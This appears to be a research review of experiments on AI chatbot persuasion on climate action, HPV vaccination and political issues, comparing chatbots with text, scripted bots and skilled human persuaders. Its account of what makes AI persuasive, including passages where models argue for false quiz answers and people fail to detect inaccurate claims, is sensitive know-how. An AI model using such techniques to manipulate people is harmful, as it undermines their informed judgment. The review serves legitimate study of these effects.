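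Remshard and colleagues also suggest that chatbots in general may motivate people, because the personalised chatbot did not significantly outperform the ordinary one. Their averages give little support for this. People who used the ordinary chatbot scored 3.43 on high-impact intentions, against 3.40 for people who did nothing. They also write that web search improved knowledge, but the web search group's ranking error was 4.18, very close to the 4.26 of the group that did nothing.

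Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change, the researchers found no sign that people's stronger intentions to take effective actions came from ranking those actions more accurately. Goldwert and colleagues found that beliefs about effectiveness accounted for only 11% of their effect on commitments. Mediation analysis can't establish causes, because people who learn more may differ in other ways from people who learn less. Still, both results suggest that the effects came mostly from something other than knowledge. Perhaps the chatbot helped by naming a next step that suited the person, which a ranking test wouldn't measure.

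The experiment can't separate the effect of the personal details from that of the climate facts, because the same chatbot had both. IWM's *AI and climate change* describes a project that compares a chatbot matched to the user's climate views with a mismatched one and a standard one. That would isolate the effect of matching on people's opinions, but not on whether they own a car.

The four groups barely differed, however, in their support for climate policies or their willingness to contact elected officials, donate money or volunteer. This is mildly reassuring, because information about personal actions can weaken commitment to collective ones such as voting and marching. In the experiment by Goldwert and colleagues, that commitment fell by one to two points more, out of 100, among people who learned about personal actions than in the control group. Messages written specifically to encourage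 collective action can do much better. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), with 31,324 US residents, the most consistently effective message stressed that acting together works and feels good, and it raised climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. That sample was drawn to resemble the US population, so its members presumably had more room to increase their advocacy than people already alarmed about climate change.

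Remshard's team measured all outcomes by questionnaire. They asked about intentions because people rarely buy a heat pump and a change of diet takes months to observe. Better-informed people may not act differently. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* covers experiments on a different mistake, about how other people view climate change, and notes that most earlier studies of it also relied on stated willingness.

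### Real participants and simulated ones

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *From Synthetic to Human*, tested climate persuasion on 1,200 real participants, 1,200 "simulated" ones and 1,200 "synthetic" ones. For each simulated participant, an LLM answered in the role of a real participant, using that person's data. For each synthetic participant, an LLM played an invented character. Within each group, participants received a personalised chatbot, a standard chatbot or a static statement. The messages followed one of four strategies: appealing to moral values, connecting the person with their future self, focusing on action, or whatever the LLM chose.

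The real people barely changed their positions, while the simulated and synthetic participants both changed theirs significantly. The simulated participants' results were closer to the human results but still overstated the effect.

In the published paper, Doudkin and colleagues report that real people's attitudes barely shifted, so any effect of personalisation on them, good or bad, was probably small. Remshard and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that a personalised chatbot can lower people's intentions compared with a static message, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Two thirds of the 3,600 participants were LLMs, so any overall average would mostly describe LLMs. According to *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), chatbots with a character and a story show more potential to raise green intentions, although it is unclear whether people act on them.

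The gap between real and simulated participants is a problem for research that tests messages on LLMs alone. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), an LLM tried to persuade another LLM to eat less meat. When the recipient played someone hard to persuade, its stated intention to do so fell during the first rounds and began to rise after about three. The researchers liken the fall to the backlash that persuasion can provoke in people, and take the later rise as a reason to simulate longer conversations. But the recipient was a model, and going by Doudkin's experiment, a real person who is hard to persuade could easily change their intentions much less.

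Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined why such simulations mislead. They used data from an experiment that tested 11 short exercises, such as writing a letter to a future generation, on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three LLMs received each person's profile, plus the text of the exercise if that person had done one, and predicted the person's climate beliefs, policy support and performance on an effortful tree-planting task. The LLMs' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, similar to the 23 to 24 points for standard regression models. But their estimates of the exercises' effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

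Some of that error comes from noise in the human results, since each exercise had only about 80 people per country, but the noise affects the regressions too. The real effects were also far smaller than 9 points. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, the original report on the experiment, reports that the best exercise's effect was 2.3% for beliefs and 2.6% for policy support. None of the exercises increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

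Belief and action were too closely linked in the simulated people. Among real participants, belief in climate change had little to do with how many trees they planted (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among the simulated ones, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt made the model reason from a psychological theory in which values lead to action. A simulated person who becomes more worried will therefore tend to do more, which real people often don't. When Li and Ji rewrote the exercises to argue the opposite, the models' predictions of attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but their predictions of action followed no clear pattern.

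Li and Ji used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may do better. Other work gives mixed results. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models playing readers of an online debate changed their views more often than real readers but in smaller steps, and they could not predict which comments people would find most convincing. Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but not consistently their size. The strongest evidence that models can predict human responses is a study by Hewitt and colleagues, described in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably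 than human experts.

Simulated participants may therefore be useful for choosing which of twenty messages to try on people first. They can't show how much a message raises intentions, so an effect measured only on LLMs shouldn't be compared with Remshard's d of 0.18. Their usefulness for choosing messages is also doubtful when the real differences between messages are close to zero, as they seem to have been in Doudkin's experiment.

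### Why concerned people move so little

A ceiling effect probably explains the result on policy support, since even the group that did nothing averaged 85 out of 100, which left little room to rise. It doesn't explain the small effect on high-impact intentions, which averaged 3.40 out of 5 without any conversation.

How Remshard and colleagues calculated those intentions may be part of the answer. For each person, they sensibly left out actions that did not apply and one-off changes the person had already made. People alarmed about climate change have so far had some reason not to take most of the actions that remain.

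People who are already concerned about the climate often don't act because of cost or effort. A chatbot can explain how much carbon a heat pump saves without making one easier to afford. In the control group of the experiment by Goldwert and colleagues, the perceived ease of a personal action predicted commitment over four times as strongly as its perceived effectiveness. For collective actions, perceived effectiveness was the stronger predictor. Arguments about effectiveness might therefore have more influence on whether people vote or march than on what they eat, but Remshard's chatbot concentrated on personal actions.

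Habits and surroundings also limit what a short conversation can do. *‘Sustainable Choices’* cites a Swedish survey in which seven in ten people called their habits an obstacle. Frings and colleagues point out that people with few alternatives to driving or flying may continue even if they think it does great harm. A personalised chatbot can steer its advice towards what is feasible, but an ordinary chatbot can do the same once the user mentions, for example, that they rent their home. This could be why the two chatbots in Remshard's experiment did not differ significantly in their effect on intentions.

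Concerned people may also gain the least from a chatbot. In a laboratory study with 178 people, Plechatá, Makransky and Böhm found that intentions rose after both a written text and an AI-driven format. The text worked better for people who were very curious about climate change, while the AI worked better for those with little curiosity. The sample is small for a comparison between subgroups, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a chatbot could change the intentions of people with little curiosity about climate change more than those of the alarmed volunteers in Remshard's sample.

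## Chatbots compared with written text, web pages and scripted bots

A health agency or charity considering a chatbot usually already has a leaflet or web page. In experiments so far, the effect of chatbots has ranged from about 5 points smaller than that of such text to about 4 points larger, on a 100-point scale. Chatbots have done best when compared with short texts.

### What conversation could add

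A chatbot can answer the objections a person raises, while a leaflet's writer has to guess them in advance. A conversation may also hold people's attention for longer, and in ten minutes a chatbot can supply far more facts than fit on a page. *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from France's national research organisation, CNRS, argues that talking through one's concerns with a trusted expert can be more persuasive than mass communication. Arranging such a talk for every hesitant person is impractical, so a chatbot might be a cheap substitute.

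According to the elaboration likelihood model in psychology, people who think hard about an argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. Someone who has to reply every few sentences presumably thinks harder than someone who only reads, which is a reason to expect chatbots to persuade more than written text. But as Argyle and colleagues point out, people who dislike a conclusion may put that extra effort into finding counterarguments.

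The main reason to expect chatbots to do no better than written text is that reading is fast. Most adults can read 600 words in two or three minutes, whereas part of any conversation is spent typing and waiting. Many people also share the same few worries, which a decent web page already covers. If the facts and arguments are what persuade people, it shouldn't matter much whether they read them in one block or in six replies.

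### Parents and the HPV vaccine

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with official health information in a trial of 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. The main measure was how likely parents said they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average at the start was about 27.

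The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message. Another read official health materials from their own country, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other two groups talked with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One of these groups used the default chatbot, which wrote in the model's usual style, with long replies and bullet points. The other used the conversational chatbot, which wrote more casually and only a few sentences at a time. Parents had to spend at least three minutes on the materials or the conversation.

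The table shows the effects immediately afterwards, compared with no message.

| Group | Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) | Points out of 100 | Words the parent received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | 13.5 | 589 to 680 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | about 12 | 821 on average |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | 8.4 | 373 on average |

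The word counts and the points for the materials and the conversational chatbot come from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a medical news summary. The default chatbot's figure of 12 points was converted from its effect size (d).

Both chatbots in this trial clearly raised intentions compared with no intervention, and the default version had close to a medium effect. But "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). The default chatbot did about as well as the official reading materials, while the conversational one did 5 points worse. By 45 days, only the materials still had an effect.

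However, the trial does not rule out a small advantage for chatbots. Based on a rough calculation from the published intervals, the default chatbot could be anywhere from 6 points worse than the materials to 3 points better. Fewer parents completed the chatbot conversations, which could have biased the result in the chatbots' favour.

An earlier paper on the trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (2025), analyses 930 of the parents. Parents spent about five minutes with the default chatbot, 70 seconds longer than with the materials, and found it more empathetic. The default chatbot also had information on each parent's main worry. Yet it had no measurable lead over the materials, and parents rated both chatbots as less effective.

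The conversational chatbot wrote less than half as much as the default version, so parents probably learned less from it, which may explain why it did worst. But its tone also differed, and the gap between the two chatbots could still be due to chance. The default chatbot also wrote more than the official materials contained but did no better, so more text isn't always more persuasive.

The researchers caution that the three-minute minimum may make the materials look more effective than they would be in ordinary use. Outside a paid study, many hesitant parents would glance at a CDC page and leave. The minimum applied to the chatbots as well, but a conversation may need it less, because people tend to answer when asked a question. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a page that people have read, whereas an agency may need to compare one with a page that goes mostly unread.

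Chatbots did slightly better in a larger trial with an older model. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* covers 7,368 Americans surveyed in October 2025. Some had unvaccinated children and others had no children yet, and all had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Each participant talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a CDC brochure, or talked with the model about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine conversation raised intentions by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5.

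The chatbot's lead of about 2 points over the brochure was not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that the true difference could range from 1 point in the brochure's favour to 5 points in the chatbot's. The results of this trial and the one by Sehgal and colleagues are therefore compatible with each other, and with a small benefit from conversation that neither trial could confirm.

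People who talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine were also more likely than brochure readers to make large jumps, such as more than 30 points, although this analysis was exploratory. Perhaps they had unusual worries that the brochure did not address. Dropout did not differ significantly between the chatbot group (11.9%) and the brochure group (14.2%).

Another GPT-4 Turbo trial, by Xu and colleagues, did find a clear advantage over a CDC brochure, of 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while the conversations lasted twelve minutes on average. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes a planned online trial with US parents that will compare a purpose-built chatbot with a standard CDC pamphlet.

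### Two conflicting results on political issues

In the vaccine trials, people wrote the written text and an LLM wrote the chatbot's replies, so the groups differed in authorship as well as format. Experiments on political issues avoid this problem by having the same model write both.

Argyle's team ran two such experiments in May 2024, one on immigration and one on politics in school classrooms, with 3,681 Americans in all. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position, whichever side that was, so the results concern persuasion in general more than prosocial persuasion. Participants received one of four treatments:

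- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to their background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change

The control groups read or chatted about board games.

The generic message, the tailored message and the argumentative conversation had similar effects, roughly 2.5 to 4 points, although the researchers had predicted that effects would grow in the order listed above. The motivational interview tended to be the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more between treatments, so any advantage from arguing back and forth was probably smaller than that.

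A possible reason is that the core arguments were much the same across treatments, as the team found when it had another model summarise each participant's messages in one sentence. The motivational interviewer had instructions not to introduce new arguments. It performed poorly, as we would expect if people respond mainly to arguments they haven't heard before, although the technique may also need more than six turns.

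In their *Levers* experiments with UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI were clearly more persuasive than AI-written messages. GPT-4o's 200-word message moved people 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them 2.94 points more. That is a gain of 48%, higher than the 41% the team report. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

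Argyle's experiments could have detected gains of this size, so small samples are a less plausible explanation for this disagreement than for the one between the vaccine trials.

### Exposure time, length and model

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. The final column is the conversation's effect minus the text's effect.

| Experiment | Text | Conversation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
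| Sehgal and colleagues, default chatbot | About 600 words, roughly 4 minutes | About 5 minutes | About −1, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | One GPT-4 message | Six turns, a few minutes at most | None detected |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues* | CDC brochure | Chat with GPT-4 Turbo | +1.7 (sons) and +2.2 (daughters), not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 words | About 7 turns and 9 minutes | +2.9 |
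| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200 words | About 7 turns and 9 minutes | +3.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | CDC brochure, at least 1 minute | About 12 minutes | +4 (sons) and +3.5 (daughters) |

Exposure time is the most plausible explanation for why conversation outperformed reading in some experiments but not others. The lead was clearest where the conversation lasted many times longer than the reading probably did, and there was no measurable lead where the times were close. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, so Hackenburg's participants spent perhaps nine times as long in conversation. But the experiments also differed in topic, country and model, and none varied the time while keeping everything else the same.

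Longer exposure usually also means more information. A 200-word message has room for only a few arguments, while the official HPV materials were about three times as long. Hackenburg's team attribute much of the AI's persuasive power to how quickly it can supply relevant information. Testing whether the back-and-forth itself adds anything would require comparing a nine-minute conversation with nine minutes of reading the same claims.

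The choice of model probably matters less. Argyle's team used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4o and might have weakened their conversations. But Sehgal's team used GPT-4o, as Hackenburg's did, and found no advantage over text. Better models also improve static messages as well as conversations. None of these experiments tested a model released after spring 2025, and chatbots could perform better or worse relative to text with today's models.

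Another possibility is that conversation helps most when people's objections vary widely. Doubts about vaccines are fairly predictable, so an agency can answer the common ones on a single page. Reservations about climate change are more varied, which may partly explain why Czarnek's chatbot did better than a text on the scientific consensus. Remshard's personalised climate chatbot also did slightly better than web search on intentions, but people who search choose what they read, so this differs from a comparison with a fixed text.

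Whether the extra time is an unfair advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist studying interaction should give both groups equal time and information, but a campaigner may reasonably count people's choice to stay longer as a strength of the chatbot. Hackenburg's participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fixed fee, yet they continued for seven on average.

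Even so, GPT-4o's short message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect in roughly a ninth of the time. A campaigner who can count on only one minute of someone's attention should probably use a well-written paragraph.

### Scripted chatbots

Before LLMs were widely available, most vaccine chatbots were fairly simple scripted programs. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 review, identified six vaccine chatbots, only one of which could generate its own replies. In two of the others, a person secretly posed as the chatbot. Some scripted bots aren't limited to a menu. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* describes bots in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore that let people browse common questions or type their own.

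The best-known scripted bot comes from *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), by Altay, Hacquin and colleagues. French participants picked from 51 common questions about the vaccines and received answers that specialists had approved. After a few minutes with the bot, the share who said they would refuse vaccination fell from 36% to 29%. CNRS describes this as a 20% fall, relative to the starting share. Half of the people who used the bot said they later tried to persuade others.

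The control group hardly changed, but it had read only a paragraph of about 90 words of standard information from a government website. The bot's users received much more information and spent longer with it. They could also ask why they should trust the bot and learn who had made it, while the control paragraph named no source. The difference between the groups could come from the bot format, the extra information, the extra time or the openness about who made the bot.

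To separate these explanations, *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) tested the French answers on 716 UK adults who had described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral. The answers were arranged into 20 question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. Half the participants chose four to read, and the other half received four at random. Everyone first read the same statement about who the researchers were and why they had no commercial interest in the vaccines.

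Letting people choose which dialogues to read made no detectable difference compared with giving them random ones. The number who would refuse vaccination fell from 194 to 167 in the group that chose and from 189 to 150 in the random group. Both groups found the experience about equally engaging. There was no control group without information, so some of the fall in both groups may come from opinions drifting over time or people answering politely. Letting people pick their own concern from a menu seems to add little when all the answers deal with common concerns.

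Participants who spent longer than the median of four minutes reading improved their attitudes more than those who spent less, but their intentions did not rise more. Brand and Stafford conclude that chatbots work mainly by keeping people's attention on the information. That is plausible, but participants chose how long to read, and people open to changing their minds may read for longer.

An experiment on genetically modified food reached a similar result. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) compared a scripted bot with a plain list of the same objections and replies. Both made attitudes much more favourable and did better than a short statement of the scientific consensus. But the researchers found no evidence that the bot was more persuasive than the list, and people spent longer with the list on average.

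The bot's users chose sensibly. For three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether someone opened it was how negative their view on that point had been. But people who saw the whole list changed their attitudes about as much as the bot's users did. They could presumably skim to find the part that concerned them, and they also saw replies to objections they would not have thought to select.

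None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to a scripted bot and others to an LLM, so they can't show which is more persuasive. Comparing results across studies doesn't help much, because the French bot was tested against a 90-word paragraph about COVID-19 vaccines, while Sehgal's chatbots were tested against a full set of materials about HPV.

An LLM should have an advantage over a scripted bot when someone asks a question the script does not cover, or follows an answer with "yes, but". However, nobody can check an LLM's answers in advance. In the larger GPT-4 Turbo trial, another AI model with web search checked all 15,559 factual claims from the conversations and classed 0.4% as medically inaccurate, which is roughly 60 wrong statements about a vaccine. For an agency whose audience mostly asks the same few dozen questions, a script that specialists have approved may be safer,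 and a well-organised page may do just as well.

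## Chatbots compared with human persuaders

Until 2025, the best summaries of the evidence found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. But in 2026 experiments using typed conversations about UK policy, AI moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, while elite debaters and professional canvassers moved them 7 to 8. The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come mostly from how much it writes and how fast. Nobody has repeated the comparison by telephone or face to face, which is how canvassers normally work.

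### What an average of zero can hide

Huang and Wang's (2023) meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and human communicators. AI was less effective than humans at changing what people intended to do, but did not differ significantly in its effect on attitudes or behaviour. The AI in these experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The paper appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so most of the technology it covers predates ChatGPT.

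The later meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues covered only LLMs. It pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans (g = 0.02 in the LLMs' favour, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.09).

But an average near zero can hide large differences between studies. If LLMs beat humans by 0.3 standard deviations in half the studies and lose by 0.3 in the other half, the average is zero. I² measures the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Here it was 76%, so the twelve results differed mainly because the studies themselves differed. A charity therefore can't use the average to predict whether its own chatbot would beat its own fundraisers.

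In seven of the twelve comparisons, the LLM wrote a single message and could not reply to readers. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. The topics ranged from vaccination to propaganda and quiz questions.

Hölbling's team found that neither the model, the topic nor the format made a significant difference when analysed alone. When the team analysed all three together, LLMs did about half a standard deviation better against humans in conversations than in single messages. That would be a large difference, but the team estimated five separate effects from only twelve results. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The team warns that the analysis may be fitting noise.

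### Live contests up to 2025

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. When GPT-4 had no information about the participant, the odds of participants ending up closer to their opponent's side were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human. This difference was not significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 16% lower to 77% higher. When GPT-4 received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics, the odds were 81% higher. Human opponents who received the same details did no better than those who did not.

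The human opponents in this experiment were weak persuaders. In every condition except the one with the informed GPT-4, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue. People often persuade themselves of a position by defending it, and the average human opponent did not overcome that effect.

Human persuaders might try harder if they are paid for succeeding. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people taking a quiz earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose a particular answer. Each question had two answers, and software picked at random which one the persuader should argue for, so quiz takers who ignored the persuader would choose that answer about half the time. Quiz takers chose it 59.9% of the time with a human persuader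 and 67.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic. That is about 10 percentage points above 50% for the humans and about 17.5 for Claude.

Claude outperformed the humans by roughly 0.38 standard deviations. The average of zero that Hölbling's team found includes an earlier version of this experiment, which clearly favored AI.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and people went along with it less after they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the humans overall (62.6% against 59.3% on the same types of question), although that comparison used people from two separate experiments. The human persuaders may not have tried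 very hard, since they wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

People also change a trivia answer more easily than a political opinion. Few have friends who would mind them changing a trivia answer, and the quiz participants earned money for correct answers.

In *This House Debates AI*, 20 experienced debaters did about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, an LLM made by Meta. The LLM won 51.2% of its 100 debates against them and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors on average score. Independent raters decided who won, so the result reflects how good the arguments seemed, not how far they changed people's minds.

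*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared AI, human persuaders and a written text on US immigration, with about 280 people in each group. The AI was GPT-4o. The human persuaders were participants from the other side of the issue, who could earn $1 for changing their partner's opinion. The AI and the human persuaders received the same list of arguments, and the third group only read that list. The study aimed to move people from either side towards the middle of a seven-point scale, so only some of the shifts were towards greater acceptance of immigrants.

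The three groups ended up about equally far from the middle, with no significant differences between them, but the experiment can't show that all three methods worked equally well. The movement towards the middle was significant among people who read the text or talked with the AI, but not among those who talked with a human (p = 0.143). There was also no untreated group, and Walter excluded anyone who had started exactly in the middle, so some of the movement in all three groups may have happened without the text or conversations.

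Except in the Llama debates, the human persuaders in these contests were other online participants with little practice and small rewards. When AI ties with or beats such people, we learn little about how it compares with trained persuaders.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tried much harder to find humans who could beat the AI. Their first three experiments covered ten UK policy stances. The active control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them all to persuade by providing information, which earlier work had found most effective for changing attitudes. The table gives results in points on the 0–100 attitude scale, measured right after the conversation.

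| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The random laypeople were ordinary users of Prolific. The tournament winners came from the same site but had got through four rounds of a persuasion competition, learning after each round only whether they had advanced. The elite debaters had competed at world championship level, and each had about five practice conversations, totalling about 90 minutes, before the first experiment. The researchers also let experts choose their issues and research them in advance, and offered cash bonuses of £1,000.

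The 19 canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

All four groups of humans were persuasive, and the better-prepared groups were more so. Elite debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random laypeople did. The AI moved people about 13 points, more than one and a half times as far as the elite debaters and nearly three times as far as the laypeople. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners despite their long experience, possibly because that experience came from talking to people in person and this contest required typing.

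Selecting only the best human persuaders would not have helped much. After adjusting for chance, the standard deviation among persuaders in the same group was only about 0.7 points, so a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above the average debater to match the AI.

The AI had instructions to focus on information, while the humans chose their own approach. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. Simply telling the humans to use more facts would probably not have closed the gap, because the human conversations that did rely mainly on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

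For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters finished 4.1 points behind the AI, compared with 6.0 points for the uncoached debaters in the first experiment. (The 4.6-point gap in the table pools all three experiments.) The coaching may have helped by a point or two, but we can't be sure, because the two figures come from different experiments. The debaters had gained practice in the meantime, and those who came back for coaching may have been more motivated.

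### Slowing the AI down

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Over a typical six-round conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,760 words and the debater 320.

To find out whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment. Software delayed its replies by about 92 seconds on average. Length was harder to control, because some models kept overshooting their word limit and others kept undershooting it. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using this rule:

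target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ share still to collect

If the debaters averaged 51 words per message and a model had averaged 60 halfway through the experiment, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, to bring its overall average down to 51. The slowed-down AI actually averaged 55 words per message.

The AI limited to shorter, slower messages finished 4.2 points behind the unrestricted AI, about the same as the coached debaters, who finished 4.1 points behind. Participants were randomly assigned to the fast or slow AI, so this is good evidence that length and speed together cause the AI's lead over coached debaters. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Long messages might work nearly as well when they arrive slowly, or people may lose interest while they wait.

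Length and speed probably don't explain all of the AI's lead over ordinary people. Subtracting 4.2 points from the AI's overall effect of about 13 leaves nearly 9, well above the 4.7 points for random laypeople. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that even at human speed, the AI argued about as well as an elite debater.

### Claim density as the explanation

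Hackenburg's team think length and speed matter because they affect how many fact-checkable claims the AI can make, which the team call claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI about 12. Participants noticed the loss of information more than any loss of warmth. They rated the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was.

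Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims in a group accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups and among the AI groups. After adjustment for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

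All of this is consistent with the number of claims being the cause, but the researchers did not randomly vary that number on its own. A debater who knows an issue well will probably make more claims, but also choose better ones, answer objections more directly and sound surer, and any of these could persuade people. If the number of claims is the cause, each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim.

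The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well, accounting for 75% of the differences between groups. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. A health agency has to get its facts right, so it can't simply tell a chatbot to make as many claims as possible.

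Other experiments give mixed support for the role of claim density. *Just the facts* tested a conspiracy-debunking chatbot by changing one feature at a time. Telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced the average fall in belief in the conspiracy from 10.9 to 3.8 points, so factual content clearly matters. The amount seemed to matter less. When told to be brief, the chatbot wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims (18 per conversation, down from 26), yet belief fell by slightly more than with the full-length version.

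This result leans against an effect of claim density but doesn't rule it out. In Hackenburg's experiment, tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting claims from 26 to 18 would reduce the gain by only about 1.5 points. The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, and a loss of 1.5 points is at the very edge of the range consistent with its data.

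Walter's experiment points the other way more strongly. The AI typically made five arguments per conversation and the humans three, but the more arguments the AI made, the less the participant moved towards the middle. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information and put people off. But a chatbot is also likely to keep trying new arguments when someone won't budge, so the resistance may have led to the extra arguments. Walter counted broad arguments, such as the effect of immigration on economic growth, while Hackenburg's team counted individual factual claims, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

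When chatbots outperform people, it isn't always because they write more. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It wrote less than its human opponents but still beat them when it had personal information. In the quiz experiment, DeepSeek wrote over three times as much as the human persuaders and did not significantly outperform them overall.

Liu and colleagues favour another explanation, that LLMs sound more certain. In their quiz, Claude's heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally" was associated with part of its lead. Hackenburg's team did not find this pattern. Their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for these and other signs of confidence did not reduce the AI's lead. Confidence may matter more when people are guessing at trivia and have little else to judge by.

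One might also expect a good persuader to work out what the other person knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader tried to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. The persuader knew all the effects of each proposal and the target knew only some, so the way to win was to reveal the facts that would appeal to the target and hold back the rest. In one version the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in another the persuader had to find out by asking.

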